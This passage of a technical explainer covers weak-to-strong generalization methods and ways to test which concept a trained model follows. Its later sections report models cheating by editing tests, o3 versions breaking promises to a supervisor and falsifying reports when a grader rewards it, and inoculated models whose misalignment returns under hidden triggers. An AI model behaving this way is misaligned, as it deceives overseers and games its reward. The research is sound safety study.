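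## Strengthening the wanted concept and weakening its rivals

Freezing weights and stopping early limit how far training moves a model, but they don't change which concepts it favors. Some other methods try to strengthen the wanted concept through extra text, a different loss or better labels. Others try to weaken a rival concept that someone has already identified.

### Fine-tuning on unlabelled text

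In generative fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model to predict text from the task before they train it on labels. This step can make a concept more salient if the concept helps predict the text. Burns and colleagues point to a 2017 study in which a language model trained on online reviews came to represent their sentiment prominently. A review that starts negative will probably stay negative, so tracking sentiment helps the model predict the next word.

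The team tried this on reward modelling, where plain fine-tuning had recovered only about 10% of the performance gap (PGR). They first trained the student to predict all the candidate replies, without showing it which ones raters preferred, and then fine-tuned it on the weak labels. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The strong ceiling model got the same extra training, so a better model alone doesn't explain the gain. Also using correct labels to choose when to stop fine-tuning brought PGR to 30–40%.

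The replies included the ones that raters ranked worst, so the text didn't directly reveal the preferences. But some replies may have come from people or from stronger models, and a student that learns to predict those has trained on better work than its supervisor could produce. It might then recognize a good reply partly by how familiar it is. Burns and colleagues suggest collecting replies only from weaker models, but they left that for later work.

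The method can also strengthen a rival. In the earlier ridge example, the weak labels were 0.6y + 0.49z, where y is the correct label and z is an unrelated error. Suppose that both features start with a variance of 1/4 and that generative fine-tuning can raise either variance to 4.

| Feature that grows | Student learns | Accuracy on the sign of y |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12y + 0.10z | 78% |
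| y | 0.48y + 0.10z | 94% |
| z | 0.12y + 0.39z | 59% |
| Both | 0.48y + 0.39z | 78% |

Hesitant answers tend to stay hesitant throughout, so text from the science answers might make tone more salient and do little for correctness. Probing for tone and correctness before and after the extra step would show which gained more salience.

### The confidence loss

The confidence loss lets the student's own predictions count as labels. For an input x, let f(x) be the student's probability of "yes" and f_w(x) the weak label. The student's verdict, f̂(x), is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The loss is

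$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\, f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\, \hat f(x)\big)$$

where CE is cross-entropy. This is the same as training the student on a single blended label,

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x)$$

Burns and colleagues raised α steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the weak label for a science answer is 0.4, the student's output is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5. If the output stayed at 0.7, the blended label would change as follows.

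| Point in training | α | Blended label | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.40 | Down |
| 4% | 0.15 | 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.49 | Down |
| 20% onwards | 0.75 | 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 = 0.85 | Up |

Early in training, the weak labels determine what the student learns. Later, the student can keep its own answer when it differs from the weak label. If that answer is correct, the loss has prevented the student from learning the label's error.

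On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The threshold also relies on some information about the task. Because the classes were balanced, the team set it separately for each batch so that half of the examples were above it. This balancing usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few settings. It is practical only when there are few classes, so the loss is hard to apply to written answers.

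EleutherAI tested the loss with Llama 3 8B as the student, and it beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. If each loss were equally likely to win on any dataset, it would win on 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. But two tests that also account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the drops in performance on the other five datasets must have been large compared with many of the gains. OpenAI's results also show little benefit for models of roughly this size, so the experiment doesn't contradict the large effect at larger gaps between supervisor and student.

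EleutherAI found no consistent gain from other ways of relying on the student's representation. The team trained nearest-neighbour and linear probes on the middle layer with weak labels. They then tried using the probes' predictions directly, replacing the weak labels with those predictions, and dropping the 10% of labels that disagreed most with the probe. All three did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, although the probes occasionally beat the student on individual datasets. The repeated relabelling described earlier didn't consistently help either. One possible reason is that ordinary training already brings out nearly all of an 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge of these tasks.

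### How confidence can entrench a rival

Nothing in the confidence loss distinguishes a well-founded disagreement from a bad one. Suppose the student leans towards judging the science answers by tone, and gives a confident but false answer a 0.7 probability of being correct. The topic is familiar to the labeller, who correctly labels the answer 0. With α at 0.75, the blended label is

$$0.25 \times 0 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.75$$

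so this example pushes the student's output up, away from the right verdict. Even if the output were already 0.9, the label could bring it down only to 0.75, which still means "correct".

The only evidence against tone in the labels is the 100 conflict cases that the labeller marked correctly. After training, the student can disagree with all of these labels if it started with a lean towards tone, or with the 100 labels that followed tone if it started with a lean towards correctness. A slight initial lean can therefore determine whether a student trained on labels that are 90% accurate reaches 80% or 100% accuracy.

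The large gains at OpenAI suggest that the students there leaned towards the right concept. Someone using a new dataset could check whether their student does too by collecting trusted labels for cases where the student and supervisor disagree, around when α reaches its full value. If the supervisor is right more often than the student in those cases, the loss will probably do harm. The check matters most when the supervisors are people, because a pretrained model may represent their mistakes prominently.

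### Asking the student to rewrite the labels

Label refinement replaces the weak labels before fine-tuning begins. The version by Somerstep and colleagues has three steps:

1. Set aside a few questions with the weak supervisor's answers.
2. For each remaining question, put those examples in the strong model's prompt and sample a new answer.
3. Fine-tune the strong model on the new answers, without the examples in the prompt.

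In their theory, the pretrained model is a mixture of concepts, and its answer to a question x has the distribution

$$P(y \mid x, \text{examples}) = \sum_k p(y \mid x, k)\;P(k \mid x, \text{examples})$$

The first factor is what the strong model would answer under concept k, and the second is how much weight that concept gets. The examples affect only the second factor. In the earlier pirate experiment, the weak answers raised the weight of the pirate persona, while the facts came from GPT-3.5.

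If the prompt contains m examples and the model then trains on n refined labels, the expected squared error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{d\sigma^2}{n} + \sum_{k \neq k_*} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k_*}}\, e^{-m\rho}$$

where d is the number of input dimensions, σ² is the noise variance, α_k is the weight of concept k before any examples, and k\* is the wanted concept. The rate ρ measures how informative each weak example is. If the pirate persona starts with a weight of 1% and ρ is 0.5, the second term is 99e⁻⁵, or 0.67, with ten examples and 0.0045 with twenty. For a supervisor with a systematic bias, ρ is proportional to the square of the overlap between its version of the concept and the true one. Halving the overlap therefore quadruples the number of examples needed.

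The proof assumes that the supervisor's answers overlap with no concept except the wanted one. The labels for the science answers violate this assumption because they match tone as often as correctness. Used as examples in a prompt, they would raise the weight of both concepts equally, and the refined labels would follow whichever concept started with the higher weight.

Somerstep and colleagues compared refinement with two alternatives for teaching GPT-4o-mini the pirate persona. One was bootstrapping, in which the weak supervisor trains GPT-3.5, which then trains GPT-4o-mini. The other was a stand-in for the confidence loss, which they couldn't apply without access to the model's weights. The stand-in paired each question with two training answers, one from the supervisor and one from GPT-4o-mini itself. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy and for style.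 The table averages the scores over four weak supervisors.

| Method | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: style | AlpacaEval: accuracy | AlpacaEval: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Stand-in for the confidence loss | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

Bootstrapping transferred the persona along with many of the supervisors' errors. The stand-in preserved accuracy but transferred much less of the persona, as expected from averaging the weak answers with the model's old ones. Refinement best balanced persona and accuracy, though its style score on AlpacaEval was lower than bootstrapping's.

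In mathematics, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on weak models' solutions often made it substantially worse, while fine-tuning it on refined solutions improved it. Even refined solutions gave GPT-4o-mini only limited gains. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student performs better than it did before fine-tuning. A positive PGR doesn't require this, because its baseline is the supervisor.

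### What refinement leaves behind

The follow-up paper *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that refinement usually leaves an error that more data can't remove, because a prompt with a fixed number of examples rarely reduces the weight of every wrong concept to zero. If the ordinary assistant persona keeps a weight of 20%, about a fifth of the refined answers will lack the pirate voice, however many answers the model generates. In the earlier bound, this error vanishes only because the number of examples in the prompt can grow without limit.

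The follow-up proposes an idealized alternative, which is to separate the strong model's concepts first and then choose among them:

1. Estimate the concepts in the strong model's outputs and in the weak supervisor's outputs.
2. Match each of the supervisor's concepts to the closest one in the strong model.
3. Use the supervisor's weights for the concepts, but the strong model's answers under each of them.

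With enough data, this recovers the target exactly if the concepts are distinguishable and each of the supervisor's distorted concepts is still closer to the model's matching concept than to any other. The second condition fails if a labeller's concept of correctness is closer to the model's concept of confidence than to the model's concept of correctness.

In a small test with GPT-4o-mini, the team grouped the strong model's answers into clusters and fine-tuned it on the cluster closest to the weak answers. This taught the model the persona without reducing its accuracy. Refinement also kept the accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona, and plain weak training lost accuracy. The test assumed that the base model mixed one desirable persona with one undesirable one, which makes clustering much easier than it would be for mathematical reasoning. The team doubts that the procedure is practical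 for mathematical reasoning.

### Choosing which labels to trust

One can also discard unreliable labels instead of rewriting them. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5 to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70 to 80% accurate.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small neural network to predict whether a weak label is correct. Its input is the supervisor's final-layer activations at the last token of the supervisor's answer. The network, which they call a neural trust function, is thus a nonlinear probe for correctness on the supervisor rather than the student. They train it on a dataset with correct labels, then use it to score the supervisor's answers on another dataset that has none. The student trains on the answers with the highest scores.

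The table gives accuracy in percent. "Unfiltered" means the same number of weak labels without selection by trust.

| Task | Supervisor and student | Untrained student | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B and 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
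| Competition mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B and 13B | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

PGR would hide much of this improvement. In the first row, the supervisor's accuracy is 43.1%, so the untrained student already has a PGR of 0.81. Unfiltered labels raise it only to 0.83. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure recovery from the untrained student's score. By that measure, unfiltered labels recover 12% of what correct labels would add, and trusted labels recover 96%.

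Cleaner labels are only part of the explanation, since in the last row the trusted labels worked better than the correct ones. About 95% of the chess labels that passed the filter matched the dataset's answers. Replacing the other 5% with the official moves lowered the 14B student's accuracy from 44.1% to 43.6%. Many of the supposed mistakes were good moves, and two thirds of them led to checkmate. The filter also favours easier puzzles, but unfiltered puzzles with the same spread of difficulty helped only the 1.7B and 4B students, not the 8B and 14B ones. Most of the benefit seems to come from which puzzles the filter keeps, for reasons beyond difficulty.

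Good labels also make it possible to train a chain of models, each supervising the next. Burns and colleagues found that this bootstrapping improved PGR on chess, but helped little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. With trust functions, a chain from Qwen3 0.6B to the 14B model reached 48.2% on the chess puzzles, compared with 44.1% for direct supervision by the smallest model and 39.1% for a chain without filtering.

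In the science example, a perfect filter would break the tie between the two concepts. It would drop the 100 conflict cases that the labeller marked by tone and keep the 100 marked correctly. Correctness would then match all 900 remaining labels, while tone would match only 800. But most or all of the dropped cases would concern topics unfamiliar to the labeller, so the student could still learn a rule that holds only for topics the labeller knows.

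A real filter requires correct labels from a similar task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that trust functions worked on new datasets in the same format but got worse when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. Like any probe, a trust function could also learn a rival concept, such as whether the supervisor found the question easy. Human supervisors have no activations to read, so filtering their labels would require some other information about their reliability.

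A small set of correct labels from the target task can help to choose a cut-off. If n of these examples score above the cut-off and a share r̂ of their weak labels is wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share of wrong labels is at most

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 500 such examples, 4% wrong labels and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 9.5%. This holds for a cut-off chosen in advance, but trying many and keeping the best requires a stricter calculation.

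### Removing a rival's direction

When a rival is already known, training can proceed as if the model didn't represent it. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) for this purpose in 2025. For a rival with a single direction u of length 1, the method replaces each activation vector h during training with

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

which leaves no component along u. It removes the same component from the gradients. After training, the model runs normally.

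In the earlier least-squares example, leaving out the tone feature raised the student's accuracy from 90% to 100% with the same labels. If the weight on tone starts at zero and the feature is left out throughout training, the weight stays at zero, so restoring the feature afterwards doesn't lower accuracy.

Removing a rival concept is harder in real representations. If the directions for correctness and tone have a cosine similarity of 0.6, removing tone also removes 36% of the variance along the correctness direction. If the estimated direction for tone is off by 20°, about 12% of the variance in tone remains, and the student may learn to amplify it. In a deep network, later layers might also reconstruct the rival from other features. Some rivals also help determine the right answer, like the word "not" in the sentence-pair task, and removing them would damage the wanted concept.

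*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested CAFT and several alternatives on nine tasks. The training data for each task showed a wanted trait and an unwanted one together, such as answering in French and giving harmful advice. On average, CAFT fell short of the best available trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The confidence intervals were wide and results varied considerably between tasks, so this isn't strong evidence against CAFT.

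### Naming the unwanted trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts and not the model's activations. Two teams introduced it under that name in October 2025. Each training prompt includes an instruction to show the unwanted trait, and the instruction is left out when people use the model.

Training changes a model less when the model already gives the training answer a high probability, and the method relies on this. If a model has a 1% probability of showing a trait but the training answers always show it, the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and the gradient on the trait's logit has a magnitude of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If an instruction raises the probability to 90%, both fall to about 0.1, so training changes the weights much less.

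In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and often in capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals. However, the Spanish instruction also weakened the learning of capitals in GPT-4.1, though not in a smaller Qwen model.

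The same team found that a single instruction calling the model a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three narrow datasets. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. For insecure code, a more specific instruction saying that the model's code often has a subtle error also worked. A third instruction with similar wording but no mention of errors did not work, so the effect depends on what the instruction means, not just on adding text.

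In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran a test that is closer to weak supervision because the labels themselves favoured a rival concept. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. An instruction to score reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Instructions that named an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, worked much less well.

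For the science answers, the instruction could be to mark confident-sounding answers as correct, which would account for 900 of the 1,000 labels. The other 100 are conflict cases that the labeller labelled correctly, so most of the remaining training pressure would favour correctness. If the labeller had labelled every conflict case by tone, the instruction would account for all the labels, and the student would have little left to learn about correctness from training.

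### Choosing an inoculation prompt

A good inoculation prompt should bring out the unwanted trait before training. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the trait and how well the prompt then worked in training. The correlation between the two was 0.57 to 0.90 in the four settings where it could be calculated. It couldn't be calculated for a pretrained Qwen model that didn't follow instructions, because none of the prompts made the model cheat on coding tests. Several of those prompts still reduced cheating after training, so a prompt that doesn't bring out a trait beforehand may still work.

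Small differences in wording can matter. In a task meant to reduce agreement with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". It is therefore worth training with several prompts and comparing the results on conflict cases.

Wichers and colleagues found that using an inoculation prompt on data without the unwanted trait did not significantly reduce performance on the tasks they tested. But on one of two datasets, it made the model worse at following instructions in general.

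### When the trait comes back

An inoculated model may still have learned the trait but show it only under certain conditions. Tan and colleagues found that system prompts never used in training, including a short one about the kind of code the model writes, could bring back broad misalignment. Riché and colleagues report that even prompts that negate the inoculation prompt, copy its structure or share its keywords can do this. A test with ordinary prompts would miss such triggers.

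*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a stratified form of inoculation prompting that reduces leakage, although the model still shows the unwanted trait when a prompt explicitly asks for it. One extension adds a password to the inoculation prompt and trains the model to show the trait only when both are present. The model still has the trait after this training, but the prompt or the password alone produces it much less often than the two together.

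Riché and colleagues replace the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on separate data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze this adapter, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the task.
3. Remove the first adapter and keep the second.

The first adapter serves the same purpose as the instruction, because it makes the model show the unwanted trait from the start of training on the task. The method also works for traits that no prompt can bring out. In one test, the training answers were in French encrypted with a letter-shifting cipher that the model couldn't use on request. The wanted trait was French and the unwanted one was the cipher. Inoculation prompting didn't stop the model from learning the cipher. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the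 training data contained no unencrypted French.

The basic adapter method also created fewer and weaker hidden triggers than prompting did. It suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting did. Two variants with adjustable adapters kept more of the wanted traits, but they suppressed the unwanted ones less strongly and created more triggers.

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 report by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation prompting during production training led to 75 to 90% less emergent misalignment from cheating. They also warn that an instruction to misbehave can lead a model to try more unwanted strategies during reinforcement learning. The model generates its own answers there instead of training on fixed ones, so the instruction also changes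 which behaviours it tries and can be rewarded for.

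## Testing which concept the trained model follows

The confidence loss, inoculation prompts and similar methods can make a student more likely to learn the wanted concept, but they don't guarantee it, and overall accuracy can't show whether they worked. Suppose judging by tone and judging by correctness give the same label for 950 of the 1,000 science answers in a test set. A student that judges only by tone gets those 950 right and the other 50, the conflict cases, wrong, so it scores 95%. A student that judges by correctness but makes a random mistake on one answer in twenty also scores about 95%. On the conflict cases alone, the first student scores 0% and the second scores about 95%.

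The conflict cases should include confident answers that are false and hesitant answers that are true. If they were all confident and false, a student that marked every answer as incorrect would score 100%.

### How many conflict cases to use

If a student gets a share p of n independent cases right, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for questions scored right or wrong. The error is largest when p is 0.5.

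| Conflict cases | Standard error at 50% | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | ±14 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±10 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | ±7 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | ±5 points |

Fifty conflict cases are plenty to distinguish a student that nearly always follows tone from one that nearly always follows correctness. But many students will follow a mixture, and it takes about 200 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that a student's true score is 60% rather than 50%. If only one answer in twenty is a conflict case, finding 200 in a random sample means labelling about 4,000 answers, so writing conflict cases or searching for them usually takes less work.

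The formula fails for extreme scores. If a student gets none of the 50 cases right, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that intervals based on this formula are generally too narrow on small test sets. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. For 0 out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.84/(50 + 3.84), or 7.1%.

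Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the 50 cases are ten questions with five wordings each, a student may give the same verdict on all five wordings of a question. The 50 cases then give only as much information as ten, and the standard error at 50% is 16 points. Writing new questions therefore improves the estimate more than rewording old ones. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

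Testing both students on the same cases and analysing the difference case by case allows a more precise comparison of two training methods. With 200 cases and scores of 60% and 50%, treating the results as independent gives the difference a standard error of 4.9 points. If the students' results have a correlation of 0.5, the paired analysis reduces the standard error to 3.5 points.

### Building the cases

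To build conflict cases, researchers must guess which rival feature the model might be following. If they suspect tone, they can rewrite a false answer to sound confident and a true one to sound hesitant, then check that the content hasn't changed. They can also assign the rival feature at random, as Canavan and colleagues did with a professor's support for one of two solutions.

Rewriting answers also allows a test that doesn't require correct labels. Suppose a student is given a confident and a hesitant version of each answer, and labels 70% of the confident versions correct but only 40% of the hesitant ones. Tone must have changed its label on at least 30% of the answers, regardless of which are true. The test only detects reliance on tone, so a student that passes might still base its labels on another feature, such as length.

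A low score on conflict cases can also mean they are harder than the other cases, as in the sentence-pair tests described earlier. Scoring the strong ceiling on the same cases can help check for this. If the ceiling does well and the student doesn't, difficulty alone is an unlikely explanation. If both do badly, the ceiling may have learned the rival too, or the cases may be too hard for the model.

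Broader sets of conflict cases can reveal rival concepts that a single test would miss. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) created 69 differences between training and test data to test whether reward models had learned to judge how well a reply follows instructions. By default, the models had not learned this and favoured personas that resembled internet text. Methods based on the models' internal representations did better than standard fine-tuning but still often failed to separate instruction-following from behaviours that tend to accompany it.

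### When the supervisor is the rival

The hardest rival concept to test for is "what the supervisor would say", because it differs from the truth only where the supervisor is wrong. We therefore can't use the supervisor's own labels to tell the two apart.

Christiano and colleagues contrast the human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude, with a "direct translator", which converts what the model has worked out into terms a person would use. Both fit the training data perfectly if the person makes no mistakes in it, but a single mistake makes the simulator fit better.

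Testing on the supervisor's own labels makes the problem worse. The table shows how three student models score on the original 1,000 science answers, where the supervisor labelled 900 of them correctly.

| What the student learned | Agreement with the labeller | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 90% | 100% |
| Confidence | 90% | 80% |
| The labeller's full procedure | 100% | 90% |

Someone with only the labeller's labels would choose the model that imitates the labeller, and couldn't tell the best student from the worst. EleutherAI therefore concludes that even when a model generalizes well, verifying this requires a more reliable source of truth than ordinary human supervision.

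The published weak-to-strong results may understate the problem of imitation, because pretraining is likely to prepare future models to imitate people far better than it prepared the student models in these experiments to imitate small models. Burns and colleagues call this concern "imitation saliency". They suggest checking whether the results hold when people supervise, for example by having third-graders supervise today's strongest models.

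More feedback of the same kind can't guarantee a solution. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can use the reports to check answers about temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but they have no measurements of sunshine, so they can't check answers about it directly. An honest AI would report its best guess about the sunshine, while another might give whatever answer its evaluators would judge to be true. Friedl and colleagues prove that if feedback depends only on the AI's behaviour, no training method based on it is certain to produce the honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct.

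The theorem rules out certainty but doesn't establish how likely the dishonest outcome is. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the AI's internal workings.

### Borrowing a better labeller

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) proposes studying the problem on tasks that specialists can do but unaided non-experts can't. For the science answers, a non-expert could supply the training labels, and a specialist could label the test cases that the non-expert got wrong. A student that gets these cases right isn't merely imitating the non-expert, but as in the easy-to-hard experiments, it might still be predicting what a specialist would say.

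Specialists' time is expensive, so they should first label the cases on which the student and supervisor disagree. Let d be the share of test cases on which they disagree, and q the share of those on which the student is right. On a yes-or-no task,

$$\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy} = dq - d(1-q) = d(2q-1)$$

If the student and its supervisor disagree on 10% of cases, and the student is right in 80 of 100 labelled disagreements, it is 6 points more accurate than its supervisor, with a standard error of 0.8 points. Labelling 100 random cases instead would give a standard error of about 3 points. Labelling only disagreements measures the difference in accuracy between the two, so it can't find mistakes they share. If the student imitated its supervisor perfectly, the specialist would have no disagreements to label.

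### Easy cases and consistency checks

If no specialist can label the hard conflict cases, easy ones can partly replace them. In the earlier stolen-diamond example, Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weak AI control the vault, so that any tampering with the cameras is obvious to people. These cases can expose a model that only reports what the cameras show, but not a human simulator, which would also answer correctly because a person would notice the tampering.

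Performance on easy cases may not carry over to hard ones either. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on chess puzzles that were easy for people, rated at most 900 or 1,200 in difficulty. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher, but on the hardest puzzles they did worse than without fine-tuning. A test that only included puzzles rated up to 1,500 would not have shown this decline.

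Consistency checks work on hard cases too, because they don't need correct labels. One can reword a question, ask about both a statement and its negation, or ask the model about what its answer implies. If it judges both statements true or both false in 12% of statement–negation pairs, one of the two answers in each of those pairs is wrong, so its error rate across all the pairs is at least 6%.

Consistency checks are better at finding errors than at showing that a model has learned the intended concept, because mistaken beliefs can also pass them, as with CCS.

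### Probing a model that gives wrong answers

A trained model may still represent the correct answer when it outputs a wrong one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether probes can recover the correct answer from models trained to make systematic mistakes on certain prompts. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a plausible but wrong rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, the labels for "Bob" prompts marked a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

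The team fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. They trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. The best method ran each question through the model with both possible answers and trained a linear probe on the two activation vectors together. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between Bob's prompts and Alice's.

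In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's own labels and 0.87 for one trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions. It therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two probes.

On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe can learn to predict either, and which one it learned depended on the layer. Probes on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer on Bob's prompts. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead, and the earliest layers contained little useful information.

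Mallen and colleagues therefore use the earliest layer that is almost as informative as the best one, meaning that its margin above chance on new questions of the training kind is at least 95% of the best layer's. If chance is 0.5 and the best layer scores 0.95, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.45, or about 0.93. This rule doesn't require any labels for Bob's questions.

A probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's output, as long as the two make different mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, they always agree, so the probe adds no information.

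The team also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without any examples of them. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern was on each new question. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector might partly have picked up on the name, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it did less well on the three datasets where the model's behaviour barely differed between the two names.

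These results may be too optimistic for ordinary weak supervision. The quirky models received correct labels whenever Alice's name appeared, which may have helped keep the truth readable by probes. A student trained only on a fallible person's labels has no separate set of prompts whose labels are always correct. The training method can also matter, since the best probes recovered 76% of the gap after LoRA and 69% after full fine-tuning.

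### Changing what a model believes about its grader

For a model trained with reinforcement learning, an important rival is "what the grader will reward", where the grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. If the grader usually rewards what users want, behaviour in training won't distinguish the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, create conflict cases by changing what the model believes. This is the experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI mentioned earlier, and it works as follows:

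1. Describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of code, such as double quotation marks, and users prefer the opposite. Describe a second world with the preferences swapped.
2. Have a language model expand each description into thousands of articles, memos and other documents. These cover what each party prefers but never show an AI acting on it, since the model might simply imitate that.
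3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of documents.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and compare their code.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would be less reliable, because the model might not believe them or might realize it is being tested. The documents also have to contrast the two parties' preferences. When the team described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the others shared it.

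Let R₁ be the rate of double quotation marks when the grader prefers them, and R₂ the rate when users do. The measure is the difference in log-odds,

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

If the rates are 70% and 30%, Δ is 1.7, so the model sides with the grader. A model that ignores both parties has a Δ of zero, and one that sides with users has a negative Δ.

To validate the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, so changes in Δ are more informative than its sign.

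Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents put two of the others in conflict, the results changed much less between versions, so the trend isn't only due to later versions learning the documents better. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

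Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

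| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The copy of the late version that expected a reward for honesty kept its promise 91% of the time. Comparing it with the other copy shows how much of that honesty depended on the expected reward, which testing the first copy alone would have missed. The late version was also more sensitive to the grader's preferences in a second test that tempted it to falsify reports.

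The method also detected a difference in models that the team hadn't trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding-style feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points.

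A similar design could test whether a student imitates its labeller. One copy of the student would train on documents in which the labeller accepts a scientific claim, and another on documents in which the labeller rejects it. Both sets of documents would contain the same evidence against the claim. If only the first copy marked the claim as correct, the labeller's opinion would be affecting the student's verdict.

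The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The method needed a lot of adjustment, and models didn't always recall the documents while working on a task. More capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their usual behaviour. If the two copies behave alike, the model may be indifferent to its grader, or the documents may have failed to change what it does. The same uncertainty applies to the attempt on Olmo 3, described earlier, which found no increase in reward-seeking.
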